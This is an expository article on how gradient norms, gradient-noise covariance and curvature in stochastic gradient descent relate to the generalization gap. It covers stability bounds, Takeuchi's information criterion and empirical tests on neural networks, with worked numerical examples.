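# How gradient norm and gradient noise during training relate to generalization

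## What are gradient norm, gradient noise and the generalization gap?

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes a few training examples, computes how the model's error on them depends on its parameters, changes the parameters slightly to lower that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The trained network usually does better on the examples it has seen than on new ones, and the difference is its generalization gap. Theoretical and experimental work relates this gap to the size of the gradients and to how much they differ from one example to the next, both of which can be recorded during training.

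### Two losses and the gap between them

Write w for the parameters of a model, a list of d numbers, and ℓ(w, z) for its loss on an example z, a number that measures how badly the model does there. The training set S holds n examples z₁, …, zₙ, which the theory treats as independent draws from a single distribution. The training loss is the average of ℓ(w, zᵢ) over these n examples. The population loss is the expected value of ℓ(w, z) for a fresh draw z. Then

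generalization gap = population loss − training loss.

Nobody knows the distribution, so in practice people estimate the population loss on a held-out test set. Most theorems concern the gap averaged over the random draw of the training set and the randomness of training. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, call this average the expected generalization error. The name is common but can mislead, because the quantity is a difference between two losses, and a small difference doesn't mean that either loss is small. For example, an untrained network with random parameters has a gap near zero but is useless. Because the population loss equals the training loss plus the gap, a change in training that narrows the gap improves test performance only if it raises the training loss by less than it narrows the gap.

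### Gradients and gradient noise

The gradient of a function of w is the list of its d partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase. Its norm, written ‖·‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Four gradients matter here.

- The per-example gradient gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on one training example zᵢ.
- The mini-batch gradient ĝ is the average of the per-example gradients over the b examples that SGD draws for one update.
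- The full-batch gradient ḡ is the average over all n training examples, and so the gradient of the training loss.
- The population gradient m is the expected per-example gradient for a fresh draw from the distribution, and so the gradient of the population loss.

One SGD update replaces the weights w with w − ηĝ, where η is the learning rate and ĝ is the gradient on the sampled batch. The gradient noise is ĝ − ḡ, where ḡ is the full-batch gradient. In *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, Wang and Mao (2022) write each update as a full-batch gradient step plus a random term that averages to zero over all the batches SGD could have drawn.

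Its spread depends on direction, so a single number cannot describe it completely. The gradient-noise covariance for one example is the d × d matrix

Σ = average over i of (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ.

For any unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the variance of the per-example gradients along u. The trace tr Σ is the sum of the variances over all coordinates, which equals the mean squared distance between the per-example gradients and the full-batch gradient.

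Averaging over a batch reduces the noise. If SGD draws b different examples out of n, the covariance of the mini-batch gradient is

C = (n − b) / (b(n − 1)) · Σ.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) derives the factor for the trace by counting pairs. Let xᵢ = gᵢ − ḡ. The squared length of the noise is 1/b² times the sum of the products xᵢ·xⱼ over all ordered pairs in the batch. In b of these pairs, an example is paired with itself, and the product averages tr Σ. The other b(b − 1) pairs join different examples. Because all n deviations sum to zero, the deviations of the examples other than i sum to −xᵢ, so the product for two different examples averages −tr Σ/(n − 1). Adding the two contributions and dividing by b² gives (tr Σ/b)(1 − (b − 1)/(n − 1)), which contains the factor above. The same count with xᵢxⱼᵀ in place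 of xᵢ·xⱼ gives the whole matrix.

The factor is 1 when the batch size b is 1, and the noise vanishes when b equals the number of training examples n. For large data sets, the factor is almost exactly 1/b; with 50,000 examples and batches of 128, it differs from 1/b by about 0.25%. If SGD may draw the same example twice in a batch, the factor is exactly 1/b (*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, 2023).

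Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, divide by n − 1 instead of n when they average the deviations. This changes only the notation, because their factor becomes (1 − b/n)/b and the product of the average and the factor stays the same. The noise itself is different when every batch consists of new data, which is the main setting of Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. There, noise means deviation from the population gradient, and its covariance is the population covariance divided by b, with no correction for a finite data set.

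Gradient dispersion connects the two settings. It is the expected squared distance between the mini-batch gradient and the population gradient m. For a given training set it has two parts:

expected ‖ĝ − m‖² = ‖ḡ − m‖² + tr C.

The first part comes from the choice of the training set and the second from the choice of the batch. If the parameters are fixed before the data is drawn, the two parts add up on average to the trace of the population covariance divided by b. Training breaks this relation because it fits w to the same examples that determine ḡ. At a minimum of the training loss, ḡ is zero, but m usually is not.

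### Splitting the squared norm

Most of the results on gradients and generalization rest on one identity. Write each per-example gradient as gᵢ = ḡ + (gᵢ − ḡ) and expand its squared norm:

‖gᵢ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + 2ḡ·(gᵢ − ḡ) + ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖².

Now average over i. The middle term disappears because the deviations sum to zero, and the last term becomes tr Σ. Hence

average of ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ.

The same steps for a random batch give

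expected ‖ĝ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + tr C = ‖ḡ‖² + (n − b)/(b(n − 1)) · tr Σ.

Suppose a model has two parameters and four training examples, whose gradients are (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Their squared norms are 9, 1, 4 and 4, with mean 4.5. The full-batch gradient is (1, 0), with squared norm 1. The difference, 3.5, is tr Σ, which is the sum of the variances along the first coordinate (1.5) and the second (2). The last two gradients cancel in the full-batch gradient but account for 8 of the total squared norm of 18.

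For batches of two, the factor is (4 − 2)/(2 · 3) = 1/3, so the expected squared norm is 1 + 3.5/3, or about 2.17. Listing the six possible pairs confirms this, since their average gradients have squared norms of 4, 3.25, 3.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 0, which sum to 13, and 13/6 is about 2.17. The measured gradient norm therefore depends heavily on batch size. For the same model at the same point, the mean squared norm is 4.5, 2.17 or 1 when the batch holds one, two or all four examples, so comparing gradient norms between two training runs means little unless the batch sizes match.

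Other statistics also measure this disagreement. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) lists several: coherence, which concerns directions that many examples' gradients share; stiffness, which measures how a step on one example changes the loss on another; and gradient diversity and the signal-to-noise ratio, which summarize agreement across examples. The ratio of ‖ḡ‖² to tr Σ is one such signal-to-noise ratio, and in the example it is 1 to 3.5.

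### Curvature and information

The theory needs four more concepts, two from calculus and two from information theory.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes the loss's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes in each direction. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, moving the parameters by a small vector δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ.

Flatness means that this rise is small. If δ is random, with mean zero and variance s² in every coordinate, the expected rise is ½ s² tr H, so a small Hessian trace is one measure of flatness. Many researchers associate flat minima with good generalization, but Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, repeat the well-known objection that the same function can have very different flatness when different parameters express it. For example, a model that multiplies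 its input by pq, the product of two parameters, can be fitted to the single example with input 1 and output 1 under the loss ½(pq − 1)². At any solution the trace of the Hessian is p² + q², which is 2 at p = q = 1 and about 100 at p = 10, q = 0.1, although both settings compute the same function. Gradient norms have this weakness too. In the same model, the squared gradient norm on every other example is about 50 times as large at the second setting as at the first.

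The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P. It is the average of log(Q/P) over outcomes drawn from Q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping Q and P generally changes its value. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same variance s² in every direction and centers a and c, it equals ‖a − c‖²/(2s²). This formula is one reason squared distances between gradients appear in bounds that start from probability theory.

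Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent. The mutual information between the trained parameters and the training set is zero if training produces the same distribution of parameters whatever the data, and it grows as the parameters depend more on the particular training examples. Strong dependence makes overfitting possible but does not prove that it has occurred.

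### What a large gradient can mean

Suppose all four gradients in the example had been (2.12, 0). The mean squared norm would still be 4.5, but all of it would come from the full-batch gradient, and a small gradient descent step would lower the loss on every example. Now suppose the gradients had been (2.12, 0), (−2.12, 0), (0, 2.12) and (0, −2.12). The mean squared norm is again 4.5, but the full-batch gradient is zero, and any small step that lowers the loss on one example raises it on another. In their analysis of SGD, Smith and colleagues call regions with a large full-batch gradient "sharp", referring to slope rather than curvature, and regions where mini-batch gradients vary widely "non-uniform".

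A short calculation suggests that a small training step widens the generalization gap only through the noise in its gradient. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), following a 2020 derivation by Liu and colleagues, compares how one such step changes the loss on a training set and on a separate test set. Each set's average gradient equals the population gradient m plus an independent error, written ε for the training set. A step of learning rate η along the training gradient m + ε lowers the training loss by about η‖m + ε‖², on average η(‖m‖² + E‖ε‖²), where E denotes the average over draws of the data. It lowers the test loss by only η‖m‖² on average, because the two errors are independent. The m terms cancel in the difference, so the gap widens by ηE‖ε‖² on average.

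For n independent examples, E‖ε‖² is the trace of the population covariance divided by n. For the four gradients above, the estimate is 3.5 · (4/3)/4, or about 1.17. Their full-batch gradient has squared norm 1, which is less than noise alone would produce on average, so these four examples give no evidence that a step would help on new data. The argument holds strictly only when the parameters are chosen independently of both sets, as at the first step of training. Later, the parameters depend on the training examples, so the errors no longer average to zero.

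The balance between the two parts also shifts during training. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) applies the batch identity to the part of a language model's gradient that belongs to a single token, the word or word fragment to be predicted. Once the model predicts that token well, the mean gradient is small and the covariance term dominates, so as the batch size grows, the expected norm shrinks only in proportion to one over its square root. Equally large gradients early and late in training can therefore have different causes.

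A small gradient norm also doesn't guarantee a small generalization gap. Lan and colleagues built two-dimensional training losses by averaging 30 functions drawn at random, with repetition, from a pool of 30. In the example they show, the training loss had a spurious minimum that was deeper and broader than the one that generalizes well. Gradient norms were smaller around the spurious minimum, but the gradients of the individual functions differed more from one another there. In real networks, *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that gradient norm had a correlation of 0.90 with training accuracy but only 0.24 with accuracy on held-out data.

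A gradient norm can be large because much remains to be learned or because the examples' gradients point in different directions, and only the second obviously suggests overfitting. Gradient-norm penalties add a term to the training loss that grows with the gradient norm, and gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. Both usually act on mini-batch gradients, which combine the average gradient over the training set with noise from the choice of examples. How much does the generalization gap depend on the norm itself, how much does it depend on the noise, and does either dependence explain why penalties and clipping sometimes improve test performance?

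## Why should smaller gradients limit overfitting?

Each SGD step moves the parameters by the learning rate times a gradient, so an example with a small gradient has little influence on the trained model. If no single example has much influence, the model should do about as well on new examples as on its training examples. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses this idea to bound the generalization gap.

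### Training twice on almost the same data

Let S be a training set of n examples, and let S′ be the same set with one example, zᵢ, replaced by a fresh draw z′. One model is trained on each set, with the same starting point and the same random choices at every step. Training is ε-uniformly stable if, for every pair of data sets that differ in one example and for every test example, the expected losses of the two trained models differ by at most ε. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002, and Hardt and colleagues adapted it to randomized algorithms such as SGD.

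Stability bounds the gap because zᵢ and z′ are interchangeable. The model trained on S has seen zᵢ but not z′, so its expected loss on z′ is the expected population loss. The model trained on S′ has seen z′, so its expected loss on z′ equals the expected training loss. Hence

expected generalization gap = E[ℓ(w_S, z′) − ℓ(w_S′, z′)] ≤ ε.

The gap is thus the average amount by which including an example in training lowers the loss on it.

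We still need to find how far apart the two runs end up. Let δₜ be the distance between their parameters after t steps and ηₜ the learning rate at step t. Each batch contains one example. We assume that the loss on every example is convex (it never lies below its tangents), that its gradient norm never exceeds L, and that it is β-smooth, meaning the gradient changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move.

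With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. Write Δ for the difference between their parameters and D for the difference between their gradients. After the step, the squared distance is

‖Δ − ηD‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2ηD·Δ + η²‖D‖².

For a convex, β-smooth loss, D·Δ is at least ‖D‖²/β. The new squared distance is therefore at most ‖Δ‖² − η(2/β − η)‖D‖², so the runs don't move apart if η ≤ 2/β.

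With probability 1/n, SGD draws the position where the data sets differ. The runs then follow two different gradients, each no longer than L, and the distance grows by at most 2ηₜL. On average,

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + 2Lηₜ/n.

Both runs start at the same point, so after T steps the expected distance is at most (2L/n) Σ ηₜ. Since the loss changes by at most L times the distance between the parameters,

expected generalization gap ≤ (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ.

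*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) restates this bound unchanged. Halving the cap L cuts the bound to a quarter, because L limits both how far one example can push the runs apart and how much that distance can change the loss. Hardt and colleagues note that gradient clipping imposes a cap directly.

Gradient noise does not appear in the bound. With b examples per batch, the differing example is b times as likely to be in the batch, but its gradient is weighted by 1/b, so each step still adds 2Lηₜ/n on average. Full-batch gradient descent therefore gets the same bound as single-example SGD if both take the same number of steps at the same learning rates.

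### How large the bound is

With n = 50,000, L = 1, η = 0.01 and a batch size of one, one pass takes 50,000 steps, so the learning rates sum to 500 and the bound is 2 · 500/50,000 = 0.02. After a hundred passes the bound is 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1 because the generalization gap cannot exceed 1. At a constant learning rate, each pass adds 2L²η regardless of the size of the data set. For a fixed number of passes, more data therefore tightens the bound only if the learning rate falls as n grows.

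L = 1 is optimistic for neural networks. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and used the largest gradient and Hessian norms recorded during training to estimate L at about 79 and β at about 1,692. In the example, L = 79 would raise the bound for one pass from 0.02 to about 125, and the condition η ≤ 2/β would limit the learning rate to about 0.0012. The network's loss is not convex, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

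If the loss curves upward by at least γ in every direction, the bound no longer grows with training time. At a constant learning rate of at most 1/β, each shared step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − ηγ, so the effect of earlier steps fades. The bound becomes 2L²/(γn), or 0.004 in the example if γ = 0.01. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the parameters, adds such curvature to a convex loss. The gradient of such a loss is unbounded over the whole parameter space, so Hardt and colleagues confine the parameters to a bounded region.

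The smoothness of the loss also matters. For convex losses with kinks, *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) cites a 2020 result that two runs of full-batch descent can end up on the order of ηL√T + ηLT/n apart, and the √T term does not shrink with more data. In more than one dimension, rounding the parameters can also drive runs apart, even when the loss is smooth and convex. But for full-batch descent with rounding, the paper finds a clear difference between stability and generalization error, so unstable training need not overfit.

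### When the loss is not convex

The loss of a neural network can have ridges. Two runs on opposite sides of a ridge move apart even when they draw the same example, because their gradients point in opposite directions. With learning rate η and smoothness constant β, smoothness guarantees only that a step on the same example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + ηβ, and this bound compounds with each step. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound for one pass of 50,000 steps is 1.01 to the power of 50,000, or about 10²¹⁶.

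Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by assuming that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the learning rate falls at least as fast as c/t, for some constant c. SGD draws the differing example within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n, and in that case the losses differ by at most 1. Otherwise the runs are identical until step t₀. By then the learning rate is small, and the later expansion multiplies any distance by at most about (T/t₀)^(βc). Together,

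expected generalization gap ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

An early t₀ makes the first term small and the second large. With the best choice of t₀, the bound is proportional to L^(2/(1+βc)) · T^(βc/(1+βc))/(n − 1).

For L = β = c = 1, this gives 2√(2T)/(n − 1), or 0.013 after one pass over 50,000 examples and 0.13 after a hundred passes. These values are lower than those in the convex example only because the learning rates sum to about 11 in the first pass instead of 500. For the MNIST network, c would have to be about 0.0006 to keep βc = 1. The learning rates in the first pass would then sum to about 0.007, which is less than a single step with a learning rate of 0.01.

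The gradient norm also matters less than in the convex case. The bound is proportional to L when βc = 1, but as βc grows, the exponent of L approaches zero and the exponent of T approaches one. Curvature and the learning-rate schedule then largely determine the bound. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) notes this sensitivity and instead uses information theory to bound the generalization gap.

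### From a global cap to gradients on the path

A global cap has another weakness. It must cover every possible data set, so the bound is the same for correct labels as for random ones, which a network can only memorize. Later work therefore puts the gradients that SGD actually meets in place of the cap. In the convex argument, the distance grows only when the runs use different examples, and then by at most the learning rate times the sum of the two gradient norms. Averaging over the data and over which example is replaced gives

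E δ_T ≤ (2/n) Σ ηₜ E‖gₜ‖,

where gₜ is the per-example gradient that SGD uses at step t. Since ηₜ‖gₜ‖ is the length of that step, the sum is the expected length of the path that the parameters travel. If the gradient norm in the numerical example averaged 0.05 over the hundred passes instead of 1, the bound would fall from 2 to 0.1, with L = 1 still converting distance into loss.

Kuzborskij and Lampert use this sum for convex losses and split each gradient into the population gradient and a deviation from it. The population gradients cannot stay large for long, because every step along them lowers the population loss, which starts at R₁ and cannot fall below its minimum R*. The deviations have variance at most σ², a cap on the gradient dispersion for a batch of one. For ηₜ = c/√t, the bound is of order

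√(c(R₁ − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n.

The part due to dispersion grows faster with T, and a better starting point reduces only the other part. The result requires a smooth, convex loss with bounded gradients and a single pass over the data. Each example is then new when SGD uses it, so the expected gradient on it is the population gradient.

For non-convex losses, Kuzborskij and Lampert replace β with a quantity that depends on the curvature at the starting point, the initial population loss and σ, but keep the cap L. On the MNIST network, their bound was about ten times tighter than Hardt and colleagues' bound. Starting from a partly trained network tightened it further.

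Zhou, Liang and Zhang (2018), in *Understanding Generalization Error of SGD in Nonconvex Optimization*, object that the next example is no longer independent of the parameters after the first pass. They instead measure the variance around the full-batch gradient, which is tr Σ at batch size one. In their proof, the expected per-example gradient norm on the path is at most √(2βR₀ + ½ν²), where R₀ is the initial population loss and ν² is a cap on tr Σ, averaged over training sets. This gives a bound for non-convex losses that covers many passes and holds with a chosen probability rather than only on average. Shrinking the gradients cannot bring the bound below a floor, which is about 0.028 for a loss between 0 and 1, 50,000 examples and a probability of 95%.

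Zhou and colleagues still assume a bounded, smooth loss with capped gradients. Their learning rate, c/((t + 2) log(t + 2)), falls so quickly that with 50,000 examples its sum is about 3.2c after one pass and only 3.5c after a hundred. In experiments, they replaced a growing share of labels with random ones and measured the variance near the end of training. It rose consistently with the share of random labels for logistic regression, a three-layer network on MNIST, and ResNet-18 (a larger image classifier) on the CIFAR-10 photographs. So the variance reflects the difference between learnable and random labels, which the global cap misses. But the experiments changed only the labels, so they do not show that lowering the variance on ordinary data would narrow the gap.

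To dispense with the cap entirely, Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the fact that a small loss forces a small gradient. A step of length ‖g‖/β against the gradient g lowers a β-smooth loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2β). If the loss cannot be negative, it must have been at least that large, so ‖g‖² ≤ 2βℓ. For squared error in a linear model this is an equality when β is the squared norm of the input. The expected distance between the runs is then at most

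(2√(2β)/n) Σ ηₜ E√(training loss at step t).

Lei and Ying also remove the cap that converts distance into loss. If ε² bounds the expected squared distance between the runs, the expected gap is at most ε√(2β · final training loss) + βε²/2. Fast training therefore keeps the runs closer together and reduces how much the remaining distance affects the loss. If some model has zero population loss, SGD can reach a population loss of order 1/n in about n steps, whereas the bound with a global cap gives order 1/√n at best. These results assume that the loss is non-negative, smooth and convex. Without convexity, the expansion factor 1 + ηβ returns. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) controls gradient norms in the same way for SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one.

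For full-batch descent, Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, keep the gradient norms themselves. The differing example now takes part in every step, with weight 1/n. Adding up its effects and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for convex losses and learning rates of at most 1/(2β),

E δ_T² ≤ (4/n²) · (Σ ηₜ) · (Σ ηₜ E‖∇ℓ(wₜ, zᵢ)‖²).

They call the last factor the path error. Their results assume only that the loss is smooth and non-negative, but without convexity the bound again includes the expansion factors. With a learning rate of 1/(2βt) at step t, their non-convex bound after 1,000 steps on 50,000 examples is about 4% of the initial training loss, but the learning rates over those steps sum to only about 3.7/β.

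The path error contains per-example gradients, although full-batch descent follows only their average. By the identity for the squared norm, the average of ‖gᵢ‖² is ‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ, so differences between per-example gradients loosen this bound even when training has no gradient noise. Near a minimum of the training loss, ḡ is close to zero, so almost all further growth in the path error comes from tr Σ.

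*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) applies the path-wise approach to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its bound depends on the norm of the training-loss gradients along the path, and the paper reports that it correlates well with the true generalization gap. The paper also proves stability of order 1/n for convex and non-convex losses, and a similar bound for a stochastic version of the flow.

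Other recent work studies whether gradients generalize, because on a non-convex loss an optimizer may reach a small full-batch gradient without reaching a minimum. At such a point, the norm of the population gradient is at most the full-batch gradient norm ‖ḡ‖ plus the distance between the two gradients. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) studies gradient noise with frequent extreme values. It cites a 2023 result by Lei that assumes bounded variance and bounds the distance between the two gradients by order ε + 1/√n, where ε now measures the stability of gradients instead of losses. The aim of *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) is to bound the same distance with high probability, using the variance of the per-example gradients around the population gradient.

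## How does gradient noise set the gap near a minimum?

Stability arguments put a ceiling on the gap, often a loose one. For a model with far more training examples than parameters, trained to the bottom of a single well-determined minimum, a classical formula approximates the gap itself:

expected generalization gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n.

Here H is the Hessian of the population loss and Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients over the data distribution, both at the minimum of the population loss. Kei Takeuchi derived the trace in 1976 as a correction for comparing statistical models. The norm of the full-batch gradient does not contribute, because it is zero at the end of training.

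### The minimum moves with the sample

Let w* minimize the population loss L and let ŵ minimize the training loss L̂. Dixon and Ward (2018), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a form of Regularization*, retrace the derivation, which splits the gap into three parts:

L(ŵ) − L̂(ŵ) = [L(ŵ) − L(w*)] + [L(w*) − L̂(w*)] + [L̂(w*) − L̂(ŵ)].

The middle bracket averages to zero because w* does not depend on the sample. The other two brackets depend on how far ŵ is from w*.

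At w* the population gradient is zero, but the full-batch gradient ḡ usually is not. It averages n independent per-example gradients with mean zero and covariance Σ, so its own covariance is Σ/n. For large n, the training loss has nearly the same Hessian as the population loss, and its gradient near w* is about ḡ + H(w − w*). Setting this to zero gives the shift

ŵ − w* ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ.

Lan and colleagues imitate this shift by resampling the training set, in their "bootstrap" account of the gap. Since the population loss has zero gradient at w*, moving to ŵ raises it by ½(ŵ − w*)ᵀH(ŵ − w*), which equals ½ḡᵀH⁻¹ḡ. The training loss has the same curvature and zero gradient at ŵ, so the move lowers it by the same amount. The gap is therefore ḡᵀH⁻¹ḡ on average, and

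E[ḡᵀH⁻¹ḡ] = tr(H⁻¹E[ḡḡᵀ]) = tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n.

Half of the gap comes from worse performance on new data, and the other half comes from improvement on the training set that does not carry over. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) notes that Stone obtained the same trace in 1977 from cross-validation, which tests a model on examples left out of training.

To check this with linear regression, suppose y = xᵀw* + ε, where ε is independent of x and has mean zero and variance σ², and the loss is ½(y − xᵀw)². The per-example gradient at w* is −εx, so its covariance Σ is σ²E[xxᵀ]. The Hessian H is E[xxᵀ], so H⁻¹Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, and the gap is σ²d/n.

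With σ² = 1, d = 50 and n = 1,000, the formula gives a gap of 0.05. The lowest possible population loss is 0.5, the training loss averages 0.475, and the fitted model has a population loss of about 0.525. For Gaussian inputs, the exact gap is 0.0513. With n = 100, the exact gap is 0.76 and the formula gives 0.5, so the approximation worsens as n approaches d.

### Noise costs more in flat directions

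Take a direction with curvature h, in which the full-batch gradient at w* is off by g. The minimum moves by g/h, and the move raises the population loss by ½h(g/h)² = g²/(2h). If H and Σ have the same principal directions, with curvatures hᵢ and noise variances sᵢ, then

gap ≈ (s₁/h₁ + … + s_d/h_d)/n.

Suppose n = 1,000 and a model has two parameters, with curvatures 10 and 0.1. A total noise variance of 2 produces a gap of 0.0002 if all of it lies in the steep direction and 0.02 if all of it lies in the flat one. The trace of Σ is 2 in both cases, so the trace alone cannot determine the gap.

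A gradient error of fixed size raises the loss more in a flat direction because it moves the minimum farther there. The squared distance is proportional to 1/h² and the loss increase per unit of squared distance is proportional to h, so the total increase is proportional to 1/h. This seems to contradict the association of flat minima with good generalization, but a shift of fixed size does raise the loss less in a flat direction.

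Rescaling a parameter multiplies its noise variance s and its curvature h by the same factor, so the ratio s/h does not change, unlike flatness and gradient norms.

### When the noise covariance equals the Hessian

Many losses are negative log-likelihoods, −log q, where q is the probability (or density) that the model assigns to the observed outcome. For such a model, the Fisher information F is the covariance that the per-example gradients would have if the outcomes were drawn from the model's predictions. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters, so the first and second derivatives of their sum are zero. Expanding the second derivative shows that F also equals the average Hessian of −log q under the model's predictions.

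If the model is correctly specified, its predictions at w* match the true distribution. Averaging over predicted outcomes then gives the same result as averaging over real ones, so Σ = F = H. The trace of H⁻¹Σ is therefore the number of parameters, d, and the gap is d/n. This is the correction in Akaike's information criterion, which Takeuchi generalized.

Regression with σ² = 1 is such a case, because half squared error is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with variance 1, up to a constant. If the true variance is 4, F and H stay the same but Σ quadruples, and the gap in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.2.

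More data does not remove such a mismatch. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, give the example of estimating a mean under the loss ½‖x − θ‖². In this case F and H are the identity matrix, while Σ is the covariance of the data, however many data points there are. They therefore object to the common practice of calling the gradient covariance the "empirical Fisher".

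### Measurements in networks

Thomas and colleagues also tested the formula on trained networks. They used five small architectures, three image data sets and several learning rates, batch sizes and training-set sizes. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 gray pixels so they could compute the matrices exactly. Soon after training began, H and F were nearly the same size. The gradient covariance had much the same principal directions but was larger.

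With both matrices computed on test data, the formula estimated the gap very well across these runs, and the trace of the Hessian alone did much worse. On 2,000 images of house numbers, Thomas and colleagues varied the width of a network with one hidden layer and, separately, the share of random labels. The formula tracked the gap more closely than the parameter count did. Most eigenvalues of the Hessian were close to zero, so the researchers discarded those below a thousandth of the largest. A lower cutoff sometimes made the estimate very noisy, and a higher one made it far too small. Because the estimate needed test data, the experiment supports the formula as an explanation of the gap, but not as a way to predict the gap from the training set.

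*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to more than 5,000 networks, the largest with about 134 million parameters. An exact calculation for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would need over 200 terabytes of memory, so for large networks they used only the diagonals of the matrices or the ratio tr Σ/tr F.

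The ratio of the traces correlated with the generalization gap at 0.98 for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, but at −0.77 for a small three-layer network on shrunken MNIST digits. Using the full matrices instead of their traces still gave −0.68 for the small network, so the approximation was not the main cause of the negative correlation. In the larger networks, neither trace alone correlated with the gap, which supports the claim that noise and curvature matter together.

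Naganuma and colleagues attribute the difference to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. They computed the matrices from validation data and left out batch normalization and data augmentation, both standard in image training. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, in which information criteria often had negligible predictive power when test and training data came from the same distribution.

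Several earlier studies assumed that gradient noise is proportional to curvature near the end of training, because H should equal F under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, explain why this assumption fails. Each training example has one fixed label, so a correctly specified model would have to give that label probability 1, which requires infinitely large weights. Proportionality also depends on the scale of the loss, since doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples Σ.

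Zhang and colleagues' derivation pairs similar examples of the same class. Swapping one example for the other affects a layer in the same way as a small change in its weights, so the two gradients differ by roughly the example's own Hessian times that change. The noise covariance therefore follows the average *squared* per-example Hessian, whereas H is the plain average. In single fully connected layers, they found that the noise variance along each Hessian eigenvector grew as a power of the curvature there. Their theory puts the exponent between 1 and 2. The measured exponent varied between layers; it was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy.

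For squared error, linear regression suggests an exponent of 1. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with Gaussian inputs, the covariance is comparable to H times the sum of σ² and the amount by which the population loss exceeds its minimum.

The exponent affects how much each direction contributes to the gap. If it is 1, every direction adds the same amount to tr(H⁻¹Σ). If it is 1.4, a direction 100 times as steep has about 630 times the noise variance and adds 6.3 times as much. Flat directions are still more sensitive to noise, but they receive so much less of it that steep ones contribute more. This is an inference from the formula. Zhang and colleagues measured noise on the training data but did not test its effect on the gap.

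### Where the formula breaks

The formula becomes infinite if a direction has gradient noise but no curvature. Directions in which no example's loss changes can be left out, because they have no noise either. Nearly flat directions are a problem because a small error in their estimated curvature greatly changes the result.

Weight decay helps because a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² adds λ to every curvature. The penalty itself cancels out of the gap, which becomes about tr((H + λI)⁻¹Σ)/n, where I is the identity matrix. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, simplify this by assuming that Σ = αH for some number α:

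gap ≈ (α/n) · (h₁/(h₁ + λ) + … + h_d/(h_d + λ)).

The sum is the soft rank of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds λ. For curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and λ = 1, the soft rank is 0.91 + 0.09 = 1. The ratio tr Σ/tr F estimates α but leaves out the soft rank. In the regression example, dividing the ratio by n gives 0.001 instead of 0.05.

On small networks trained on three image data sets, the soft rank computed from training data had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace of F. But Shoham and colleagues argue that once a network overfits, training data can't be used to estimate α, and therefore can't be used to estimate the part of the gap that depends on gradient noise. In classification, α is roughly the squared prediction error divided by the model's own uncertainty. It approaches zero on training examples that the network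 fits confidently, but confident mistakes on new examples can make it very large.

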